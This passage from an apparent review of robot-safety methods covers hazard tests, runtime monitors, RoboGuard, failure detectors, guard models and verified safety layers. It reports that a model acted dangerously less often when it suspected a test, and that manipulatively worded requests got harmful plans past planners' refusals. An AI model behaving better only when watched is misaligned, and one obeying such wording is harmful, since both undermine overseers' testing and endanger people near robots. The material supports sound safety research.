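If the robot puts the knife in the toy box even once, engineers know that this network can do so, however many other scenes it handles safely. They still have to check that the test was fair. In one of Alt's tasks, a text log listed a mug as "on the screen", and most models took this to mean a real mug standing on a monitor. The mug was a picture, and a robot that tried to grasp it would damage the screen. The three closed models recognised it as a picture when they had camera images.

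Passing a hazard test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Alt's 3,920 dangerous runs cover only eleven tasks, with the objects in fixed positions. Even if he had drawn the eleven at random from all the hazards a robot might meet, a perfect score would still be compatible with failing on up to 24% of hazards, by the formula used for physical trials. The true uncertainty is larger because he chose the tasks himself and nobody has a full list of hazards to draw from.

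A robot can also pass a test for a reason that won't hold at home. DeepSeek's model acted dangerously in 24% of the runs in which it wrote that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. Developers could also tune a model to the public tasks, so Alt is preparing a set that he won't publish. A robot may avoid harm by achieving very little. In a smaller version of RoboRisk, a commercial robot-control service called the Dream API caused no harm in 39 runs, but it safely did what it should in only 28.2% of them. Most of these tests assume that nobody is trying to cause harm, whereas Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety describes many ways people could deliberately make a robot misbehave.

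A developer could fairly reply that no test covers everything and that hazard tests find many problems for the money. A RoboRisk run in simulation averaged about four minutes and 79 cents with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. At that price, all 92 tasks could be run three times each for about $220 and finish within a day. That figure excludes the cost of the people who judged the results, and Zhu and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the simulations because it cost too much. Simulation is still far cheaper than discovering the fault on hardware. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions an evaluation in which real-robot tests were stopped after a model's unsafe actions had damaged the equipment.

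The tests are also easy to repeat, so engineers can run the same scenes on every new model and see within days whether an old fault has come back. Google already does this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest planning model for robots beat its predecessor at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. These are the company's own results. The model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), reports the same gains and tells users not to use it for any work in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

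## Checking plans and predicting failures while the robot works

Engineers use proofs, trials and hazard tests to try to establish in advance how a robot will behave in every situation it might meet. Once the robot is in use, they only need to check whether its current plan is acceptable in the kitchen where it is working, which is easier than showing that the language model always plans safely.

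In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) recommends runtime monitoring for language models because proving their behaviour before deployment is impractical. A runtime monitor watches the robot while it works and warns, stops or corrects it. It only has to examine the model's output. Robot vision researchers had already moved towards runtime monitoring for similar reasons, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) report in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*.

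### A rule that a program can check

Engineers often write rules for a monitor in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The symbol $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on", and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment". For the table-clearing robot, "never move while a hand is in reach" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{hand} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{move}).$$

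The formula means that whenever a hand is in reach, the arm is not moving. A program turns it into a small state machine, which starts in the state "kept" and switches to "broken" the first time "hand" and "move" are both true.

| Moment | Hand in reach | Arm moving | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | kept |
| 2 | yes | no | kept |
| 3 | yes | yes | broken |
| 4 | no | yes | still broken |

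The program can also test a plan before the robot starts. Suppose the language model plans to grasp a plate, carry it to the sink and come back for a cup. The program has to assume that the child could reach in at any moment, so it rejects the plan and gives a counterexample in which the hand arrives while the arm is carrying the plate. If the model then changes the plan so that the arm moves only while no hand is in reach and otherwise waits, the plan passes the test whatever the child does.

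A robot that never moves would pass too, so the engineers would add $\mathbf{F}(\text{table clear})$, which requires the table to be clear eventually. During operation, a monitor can detect when the robot breaks the rule about hands, but it can't confirm that the robot will keep the rule, because the robot might still break it later.

The program applies its logic exactly, but it relies on facts from cameras, which can be wrong. If the detector misses a small hand half hidden behind a jug, "hand" is false and the program allows the movement. At home there are no labelled images to check the detector against. Rahman and colleagues describe some partial remedies. A tracking program can detect that an object has vanished from one image to the next, and a second camera can reveal a conflict with the first. The network's confidence score is less useful, because networks often give high scores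 to wrong answers about unfamiliar images.

### Letting a language model write the rules

The rule about hands suits any kitchen. Other rules depend on what is on the table, and nobody can write those in advance for every home. RoboGuard, a system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, has a language model write them on the spot:

1. Engineers supply general rules in English. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
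2. The language model receives these rules, a list of the robot's functions and the robot's current map of places and objects. It does not receive the user's instruction.
3. The model works through the rules one by one and writes temporal-logic formulas for this particular scene.
4. An ordinary program runs the planner's plan through the resulting state machine. If the plan breaks a formula, the robot follows the safety formulas instead of the plan.

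The team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot, using seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Some requests stated the task directly, and others were worded to get around the planner's refusals.

| Requests | Carried out without RoboGuard | Carried out with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain wording (simulated) | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful, manipulative wording (simulated) | 92.3% | 2.3% |
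| Harmful, manipulative wording (real robot) | 100% | 0% |
| Safe tasks (simulated and real) | 100% | 100% |

This is a large improvement, although the real-robot tests used only 35 harmful requests and ten safe ones. By the formula for physical trials, 35 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to 8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies the formulas. They do not prove that the formulas are the right ones, and the remaining failures came from wrong formulas. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The proof still held when the team removed the step-by-step reasoning that precedes the formulas, but the share of harmful requests carried out in one set of scenes rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

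RoboGuard depends just as much on its map. In one run on the real robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about people and let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, the model wrote a new formula and the program blocked the collision. If the robot's vision had missed the person, the program would have had no formula for preventing the collision.

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, also combine a language model with temporal logic, but they leave most of the checking to the model. Their system first translates the instruction. "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

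$$\mathbf{F}(\text{heat water}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{add tea}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{serve}).$$

This formula requires each step to happen at some point but doesn't specify the order of the steps, so a robot that served before heating the water would satisfy it. VerifyLLM takes the names of the steps from the formula and gives them to a language model, rather than running the plan through a state machine. The model goes through the plan a few actions at a time and decides whether to keep, move, remove or add a step.

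Grigorev and colleagues tried this on plans that a small language model wrote for 71 household instructions and compared the results with reference plans.

| Average per plan | Steps out of place | Missing steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 16.48 | 10.28 | 9.14 |
| After checking by the same small model | 15.12 | 11.18 | 9.13 |
| After checking by Claude | 9.47 | 10.17 | 8.32 |
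| After checking by Claude, without the logic | 9.80 | 10.25 | 8.25 |

The first column exaggerates the errors. If a plan omits only the first step, every later step is one place too early and counts as a mistake. The rows can still be compared, though. Removing the logic made hardly any difference, so nearly all of the improvement came from Claude. Even Claude added almost none of the missing steps, which could include checking what is in the cup.

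### Checking a program piece by piece

When the language model writes a program instead of a plan, engineers can use the tools that programmers have used for decades to catch errors. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, which has the model write in a small language with commands such as "goto", "grasp" and "forward". Before the robot moves, a compiler checks the program's spelling, grammar and some conditions on the order of commands. For instance, the robot has to start mapping the room before it can navigate.

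The next check happens during the task, when VeBot compares each command in the program with the current map. It rejects "forward 3" if there are only two metres of free space, and "grasp cup" if the cup is beyond the arm's reach. If it can't yet judge a command, such as a trip to an unexplored part of the room, it runs the commands it has approved, sends the robot to the nearest reachable point, updates the map and continues from there. If a command fails the check, the language model receives the line number and the cause and tries again, up to five times.

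With each of five language models, VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated household tasks, while three other methods stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks with a real robot, VeBot succeeded on 80% to 93%, compared with at most 53% for the others. It reached 80% on these tasks even with the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. This is encouraging for robots that have to run their models on board.

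Success here means the program ran without a programming error, a collision or a planning failure. A program that picks up the cup of cleaning fluid and hands it to the child would pass every check, because the cup is within reach and the path is clear. VeBot also approves a command before the robot carries it out, so the check would miss a child who reaches in halfway through the movement. Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes in the surroundings to future work.

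### Predicting failure when there is no plan to read

A VLA may produce no plan or program to check, so researchers train a second, much smaller network to predict from the VLA's internal values whether the current run will fail. *SAFE* (2025) introduced one such detector, which later work uses as a baseline. The detector learns from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, and gives a risk score at every step.

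Engineers then have to choose the score at which the arm stops. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past runs without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose they have recorded 19 failed runs and 19 successful ones. They note the highest score before the failure in each failed run, and the highest score overall in each successful run. The lowest peak among the failed runs is 0.41, and the highest among the successful runs is 0.62.

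Now the robot fails for a 20th time. If conditions are the same as before, each of the 20 failed runs is equally likely to have the lowest peak. The chance that the new run peaks below the other 19 is therefore one in 20, so a threshold of 0.41 will catch it with at least 95% probability. By the same argument, a threshold just above 0.62 gives a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs. Suppose also that 12 of the failed runs peaked above 0.62 and four of the successful ones reached 0.41.

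| Alarm when the score | Failures caught in time | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| reaches 0.41 | at least 95% (guaranteed) | about 21% (4 of 19) |
| rises above 0.62 | about 63% (12 of 19) | at most 5% (guaranteed) |

Nearly all published detectors use a threshold set from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* because a missed failure can injure someone, whereas a false alarm usually only wastes time. Their method looks for thresholds that keep both kinds of error within set limits, with a chosen level of confidence. Sometimes no threshold meets both limits, and engineers then need a better detector or looser limits.

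The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 failed runs the engineers might have recorded. For the one set they have, the formula for physical trials applies, and the threshold could miss up to 14.6% of failures at 95% confidence. The engineers would need 999 recorded failures to guarantee catching 99.9% of failures, even on average. A robot that fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks would have to do about a million tasks to produce that many. Researchers therefore calibrate on ordinary failures, such as a missed grasp, and the result may not hold for failures that injure people.

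### How the detectors perform

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each burst of five movements before the robot arm makes it. If the system rejects a burst, the vision-language-action model (VLA) generates another from new random noise. On about 100,000 test bursts from simulated table-top tasks, the system caught 98% of the invalid bursts and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Each check took about 184 milliseconds.

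In the simulated runs that produced Pre-VLA's training data, about one burst in 20 was invalid. At that rate, 1,000 bursts would contain 50 invalid ones. Pre-VLA would catch 49 of them, but it would also reject about 47 valid bursts, so about half of its rejections would be mistakes. These mistakes do little harm, because the robot draws another burst.

If Pre-VLA also caught 98% of dangerous movements, and the robot always found a safe alternative, one dangerous failure in 1,000 tasks would become one in 50,000. There are several reasons to doubt that it would do this well:

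- A learned network supplied the labels "valid" and "invalid" by estimating how much each burst helped the task, with a penalty for collisions and drops. The 98% therefore measures agreement with that network and not the share of injuries prevented.
- Pre-VLA raised the average success rate only from 30.8% to 37.6%. The gain is real, since picking a burst at random from several brought no consistent improvement, but most runs still failed.
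- After five rejected attempts, the robot carries out the burst with the best score anyway. When a child's hand is in the way, all five may be bad, and it would often be safer to stop.
- With the check and the repeated attempts, each decision took 1.1 seconds on average instead of 0.6. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for most tasks. It may be for plates, but a child's hand could cross the table in that time.

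The detector by Podolinsky and colleagues, VLA-TuG, adds less than a millisecond per step because it reuses values that the VLA has already computed. The team trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, because later images show a run that has already failed rather than one about to fail. An alarm counts as a success only if it comes no later than the failure, which people marked in the recordings. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG's score for early detection was up to 30% higher than the best competing learned detector's. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help the robot choose a correction.

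Even an early alarm may leave little time to act. Rahman and colleagues list the usual responses as handing control to a simpler and safer system, calling a person, or switching to a fail-safe mode. A person called from another room will rarely reach the kitchen in time to stop a robot's arm.

### When conditions change

The argument for the 95% assumes that the new run resembles the old ones. Ward and colleagues, whose world model detects unusual runs, warn that worn parts, drifting sensors and changed surroundings make this less likely, so a robot that works for years needs new thresholds from time to time.

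Podolinsky and colleagues measured how a change of task affects failure detectors. On tasks like those used to set the threshold, VLA-TuG met its limits on both false alarms and missed failures in every repetition of the experiment where it could certify a threshold. The other detectors met both limits in 57% to 71% of repetitions. On unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG's guarantee can be weak. It met the limit on false alarms in 40% to 86% of the repetitions where it could certify a threshold, compared with at most 21% for the other detectors.

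Changed conditions can severely degrade failure detection on real robots. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAFE detector on a real arm after changing the objects, tasks, lighting, clutter and starting positions. With the VLA π0, SAFE's F1 score averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings. This score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that raised the alarm in every run would have scored 0.73.

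A constant alarm would make the robot useless, and it scores so well partly because π0 failed in more than half of these runs. Still, an engineer who relied on SAFE's results from familiar conditions would have been badly misled. Rajaprakash and colleagues raised the score to 0.54 by training the detector and setting its threshold on runs with added clutter and reworded instructions. With another VLA, π0-FAST, the same method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm.

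A home robot's tasks also vary widely in length, from clearing two cups to clearing up after a dinner for eight. Many detectors use a threshold that changes during a run, so a score that is normal after 10 seconds can raise the alarm after 30. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a changing one doesn't work when some runs take much longer than others.

### Harm that an instruction only implies

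None of these failure detectors would flag a harmful task that the robot performs perfectly. To catch such tasks, developers use guards, language models that read the instruction and flag it if it looks harmful. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested three guards on ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, changing only the reason given for each task. Human annotators judged a sample of the same instructions.

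| Reason for the request | Flagged by the three guards | Judged harmful by people |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 0% to 6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 0% to 33% | 96% |
| Harmful aim announced | 92% to 98% | 100% |

The VLA in the test, π0.5, completed about 95% of the tasks whatever reason was given, so it offered no protection of its own. A second VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, never completed a task that came with a reason, even when the reason was harmless, because it could not handle the longer sentence.

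Developers built the guards for chat, so Karne and Balaji also reset the thresholds using harmless robot instructions. With false alarms at 1% to 3%, the robot still completed between 50% and 90% of the implied-harm runs without a flag. Allowing about 10% false alarms reduced this to between 13% and 62%. At that false-alarm rate, a robot given 20 instructions a day in a household would wrongly refuse about two of them.

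The study covers one simulated kitchen, five tasks and 51 reasons, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the gap between 6% and 82% is too wide to be an accident of the sample, and ambiguous instructions don't explain it, since most people understood them. A better guard would have to work out what the action will do to people nearby. Cameras might help, but the danger often depends on facts they can't show, such as an allergy.

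### A language model checking a language model

A language model that checks another one may make the same mistakes. If the planner doesn't know that two cleaning products react with each other, a checker with similar training probably doesn't know either.

RoboGuard is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Although its planner and rule-writer both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of manipulated requests that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3%. This makes sense because GPT-4o could already identify running into people as harmful. The wording of the request had led the planner to produce a harmful plan, and the rule-writer never received that wording. The dangerous runs in Alt's tests were similar, since the model's output had usually named the hazard before the model acted. A second model given this output would have received the warning too.

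The objection is much stronger when the models lack the knowledge or overlook what an instruction implies. Using a different company's model doesn't necessarily help. The three guards in Karne and Balaji's study came from different developers, and all missed nearly every case of implied harm. A fourth, which reasons through a written policy before deciding, flagged at most 2% of these cases. In the VerifyLLM experiment, five small models each left out about ten necessary steps per plan, and Claude, a much larger model from another company, restored almost none.

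Better results are possible for more obvious errors. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* reports that one language model, criticising another's household plans, found up to 90% of the faulty actions. As with a backup controller, the important measure is how often the checker fails on the plans that the planner got wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show this.

Checks that don't use a language model avoid the problem at least partly. VeBot builds its map from a laser scanner and a depth camera, and ordinary code compares each movement with that map, so a gap in a language model's knowledge can't affect the comparison. However, the scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane and would miss a hand above it. Engineers can also put a simple layer, verified in advance, between the model and the motors, but it wouldn't account for what is in the cup.

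### What a monitor's log can show

As it works, a monitor logs the plans it rejects and the alarms it raises. Ferrando expects these records to complement the evidence that engineers gather before deployment, and notes that certification rules would have to change to accept them. The log shows how the monitor handled past situations but doesn't guarantee how it will handle new ones.

A monitor's log is incomplete even as a record of the past. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 table-clearing tasks and stops the arm in 200 of them. Nobody finds out whether the arm would have hit a child, so the engineers can't tell which stops prevented an injury and which were false alarms. They can recreate some of the 200 scenes in a simulator, or in a laboratory with a dummy hand, and let the robot continue.

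The misses are harder to find because the monitor doesn't record them. They are among the 9,800 tasks without an alarm, and unless someone gets hurt and reports it, the engineers have to look for them. If the engineers watch videos of 300 of these tasks, chosen at random, and see nothing dangerous, as many as 98 of the 9,800 tasks (1%) could still be misses.

The log, like a count of clean trials, also applies to only one version of the robot. A detector such as VLA-TuG reads the internal values of a particular network, so after each update engineers would have to retrain the detector, record new failures to set its threshold, and start a new log.

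## A safety layer small enough to prove

Nobody can yet prove that a language model checks plans correctly. For some dangers, engineers can avoid needing such a proof by giving a much simpler component, called a safety layer, final control over the robot's movements. When a large network directs the arm to clear a table, for example, the safety layer only has to keep the arm from hitting anyone.

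### An untrusted controller with a simple backup

This idea dates from the 1990s and is known as the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers first used it to try out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

1. A high-performance controller does the work, without any guarantee of safety.
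2. A safe controller can do much less, such as halt the machine or keep it balanced.
3. A monitor watches the state of the machine and switches to the safe controller near danger.

In the classic design, engineers verify the monitor and the safe controller in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda, applies this design to systems built on large models and stresses that the safe controller need not be as capable as the main one. For the table-clearing robot, a VLA could move the plates while the safe controller only applies the brakes.

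The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while recovery is still possible. An arm that moves at one metre per second and brakes at five metres per second squared travels another ten centimetres before stopping, so switching when the hand is five centimetres away is too late. Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a pendulum that falls over unless a controller keeps it upright. They calculated the set of states from which the safe controller could still recover, and the monitor switched before the pendulum left that set. They also isolated the neural network's software from the safety software on the same chip, so that late output from the network could not delay the safe controller.

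Switching back to the neural network is harder than switching to the safe controller. In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. A home robot that stopped permanently the first time a child reached across the table would not sell, so their version can return control to the neural network. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

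The safe controller doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Stops and safe distances

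Factory robots already use simple safety functions of this type. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, as well as monitored standstill, which checks that a stopped robot stays still. The standard excludes consumer products for the home, so the maker of a home table-clearing robot could use these methods but could not claim that the standard covers the robot.

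One of the methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops if the person comes too close. The minimum distance is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first term is how far the person moves, at speed $v_h$, while the robot reacts ($T_r$) and brakes ($T_s$). The next two are how far the robot moves while reacting, at speed $v_r$, and while braking. $C$ allows for a body part that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

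The survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates this distance for an industrial arm that moves at up to five metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and brakes in 100. With the default human speed of 1.6 metres per second, the distance is 23.6 centimetres before any allowance for the sensor that detects the person. If the arm had to wait for a VLA's next burst of movements before reacting, which took 384 milliseconds when measured for ScaleVLA, the distance would be about 2.7 metres. A protective stop therefore needs its own fast connection from sensor to brakes.

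Even a fast stop may be impractical at a dinner table. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum distance between person and robot of about 80 centimetres for a small arm moving at only half a metre per second. Anyone sitting at the table would probably be closer than that, so the robot would hardly ever move.

Engineers can instead allow contact but limit its energy, which also limits the arm's speed. This suits an arm with rounded edges and an empty gripper, but it would be poor protection if the arm were carrying a steak knife.

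### A barrier inequality for an arm and a hand

A control barrier function lowers the speed limit gradually as the danger gets closer. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the mathematics. Engineers choose a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative in unsafe states. In the simplest version, every command must then satisfy

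$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ starts at zero or above and every command obeys the inequality, $h$ never becomes negative.

Suppose the arm must stay at least 20 centimetres from the child's hand. With $d$ for the distance between them in metres, $h = d - 0.2$. If the hand is still and the arm approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and the inequality becomes

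$$v \le \alpha(d - 0.2).$$

If the hand also moves towards the arm at speed $w$, the limit falls by $w$. These are the limits for $\alpha = 2$ per second:

| Distance | Hand still | Hand approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 45 cm | 0.5 m/s | 0 (stop) |
| 30 cm | 0.2 m/s | retreat at 0.3 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0 (stop) | retreat at 0.5 m/s |

A small program applies the limit by replacing the VLA's command with the closest permitted one. If the VLA outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second at 45 centimetres from a still hand, the program reduces it to 0.5, but it would leave a speed of 0.3 unchanged.

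The guarantee holds only if the arm can do what the inequality requires. To slow down from one metre per second along this curve, the arm must decelerate at two metres per second squared, so a weaker arm needs a smaller $\alpha$. If a hand approaches at one metre per second when the arm is already at the limit, the arm must retreat at one metre per second. If something blocks its retreat, no command satisfies the inequality.

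### Barriers on a VLA

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *VLSA* that they were the first to put such a barrier on a VLA. Their system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to name the most critical obstacle and a detector to locate it. A program then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. Their theorem guarantees that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly, measured it precisely and enclosed it completely. All three conditions depend on image analysis. AEGIS also guards against only one obstacle, but the child's hand and the jug could both be in the way.

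Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to track moving obstacles and added ellipsoids around the wrist and forearm. The barrier calculation takes about two milliseconds. The tests used the VLA π0.5 and counted a collision when the obstacle moved more than a millimetre from where it should have been.

| Result | Without barrier | With barrier |
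|---|---|---|
| Collisions (simulated) | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Recorded contact between robot and obstacle (simulated) | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Task completed (simulated) | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Arm touched the obstacle (real) | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs |

This is a big improvement, but the robot still touched the obstacle in about 13% of simulated runs, even though the barrier has a proof behind it. The proof assumes a stationary obstacle, exact measurements and continuous control. In the tests, the obstacle moved in five of the six set-ups, and the robot had to estimate its position from camera images and send commands one step at a time. Better image analysis alone would not prevent all the collisions. In one set of runs, giving the barrier the obstacle's exact shape and motion reduced collisions only from 22.4% to 18.4%. The program also only approximates how the forearm moves, and it leaves the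 elbow and upper arm unguarded. When no command satisfies the inequality, it carries out the VLA's original command, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified backup. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

### FEARL: a large model with a small network at the end

Another approach is to divide the policy so that its last part is small enough to verify. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes one such system, called FEARL. A large model, the controller, reads the camera images and the instruction and condenses them into a summary of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety module, a small network with two layers of 32 neurons each, receives this summary along with readings from simple safety sensors and selects the robot's action.

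The safety sensors measure either the robot's position or its distance from obstacles. For distances, FEARL uses LiDAR, which measures range with laser beams. With $s$ for the sensor readings and $z$ for the summary, each safety rule has the form

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action}(s, z) \notin A_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every possible } z.$$

Here $R$ is a range of sensor readings and $A_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the set of actions forbidden there. For example, when the three middle beams all measure 20 centimetres or less, the safety module must not select "forward".

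Because the proof holds for every possible $z$, the large model's mistakes can't break the rule. If the model hallucinates an open doorway where there is a wall, its summary still consists of numbers between −1 and 1, and the proof covers all such summaries. Engineers can also retrain the large model without repeating the proof, as long as they don't change the safety module. Trial counts and monitor logs, by contrast, have to be collected again after an update.

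A neural-network verifier then divides the safety module's inputs into regions. In certified regions, the verifier has proved that the module follows the rules, so the robot carries out the module's actions directly. Elsewhere, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that would break a rule.

Corsi and colleagues tried this in three simulated settings: a flat playground with a moving disc, a room with a wheeled robot, and an outdoor area with a four-legged robot. They tested the wheeled robot with both a custom model and SmolVLA, a small VLA. Each pair of figures separated by a slash shows the result without the shield, then with it.

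| Setting | Certified share of inputs | Tasks completed | Rule violations | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, far less than the hundreds of GPU-hours for the emergency-braking proof. The shield eliminated every violation, although 100 clean episodes, the number given for each evaluation, can't rule out a violation rate of up to 3%. It did little harm to performance in three of the four cases, but with SmolVLA, overriding about one step in 90 reduced the share of completed tasks by 12 percentage points. A shield that rarely overrides the model can therefore still hurt performance.

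The certified shares also look better than they are, because in much of the input space no rule applies and every action counts as safe. Under the published rules, this is true of 64% of the playground's inputs and 75% of the outdoor ones. If the 82.7% is a share of all outdoor inputs, as Corsi and colleagues describe it, the uncertified 17.3% could make up more than two-thirds of the 25% where a rule applies.

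They also ran the system on a real wheeled robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The verifier certified 77.1% of the inputs for this version at 97.6% confidence, lowered from 99.99% to keep the calculation manageable. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 episodes whether or not the shield was on. It collided in 27.8% of episodes when the shield was off and in none when it was on. The shield was active in 7.8% of steps. In one case the tracking system got the robot's position wrong, and the robot lost its way but still avoided the obstacles. This is good evidence that the shield helps, but 18 episodes without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of up to 15%.

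### What the certificate means

The certificate is probabilistic because the verifier tests a sample of points in each region. In the simulated settings, it establishes with 99.99% confidence that the safety module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified volume. Corsi and colleagues derive a bound on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho\,\bar d\,\mu.$$

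Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share, and $\bar d$ measures how concentrated the robot's time is. If the robot spends equal time in every part of the input space, $\bar d$ is 1. With $\bar d = 1$, the bound for the custom indoor model is 0.39% of steps, or about one violation a minute at four steps per second.

A real robot's time is far more concentrated than that. This safety module has 23 inputs, and a robot that used only half the range of each would have a $\bar d$ of at least $2^{23}$, about 8.4 million. The bound would then far exceed 100% and give no information. Two similar bounds, on how often the shield is active and how much it can reduce performance, have the same weakness. The tests found no violations, but this is an experimental result that the bound does not guarantee.

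For rules this simple, engineers could more easily have a program check every action against the five indoor rules before the robot carries it out. This takes only a few comparisons and also covers the 0.5% that verification leaves unchecked. Corsi and colleagues argue that such programs, called shields, become slow when there are many constraints and a continuous range of actions, and that engineers can learn from the certificate in advance how much the robot will rely on its shield. Both are good reasons to verify the module, but the robots in their experiments chose between only three or four actions.

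### What the safety layer can't detect

FEARL's proof starts from the sensor readings, so it can't protect against a wrong reading. On the real robot, if a beam returned no valid measurement, the software recorded three metres of free space. A shiny surface can cause this, and the safety module, though working correctly, would then let the robot drive forward because of false data.

The software also averaged the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. If a hand suddenly appears 10 centimetres away where there had been a metre of free space, the average doesn't fall below 20 centimetres until all the averaged scans include the hand, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A hand moving at one metre per second covers 30 to 50 centimetres in that time. The scanner's 11 beams are 18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about six centimetres at 20 centimetres from the scanner. A child's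 wrist could fit between two beams, or pass above the plane they scan.

The rules can be inadequate too. Corsi and colleagues proved which actions the module selects but did not prove that those actions prevent collisions. When the robot faces a flat wall 16 centimetres from the sensor, the indoor rules forbid going forward, turning left and turning right. This leaves no permitted action, because the robot has no "stop" action. Such readings make up a tiny share of the input space, so they barely affect the certified volume, but a robot can easily encounter them by driving up to a wall.

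Many harms can't be detected from range or position. These measurements don't distinguish a cup of cleaning fluid from a cup of water, so FEARL could not keep a robot from handing the child the wrong one. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table. FEARL could in principle keep a robot arm away from the child, although all its tests involved mobile robots rather than arms.

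### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these designs depend on the robot always being able to make itself safe by stopping. An arm bolted to a table usually can, if it has brakes that hold when the power fails. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires industrial arms to stay in a safe position when they lose power. But stopping is the wrong response if the arm has trapped a child's fingers against the table.

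A two-legged humanoid robot has a more basic problem, because it needs power to stay upright. Mint reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 90 kilograms and quotes a safety engineer who warns that one could fall and crush someone if it lost power. The German company Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram model first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases so they won't fall. ISO is still working on a standard for this hazard.

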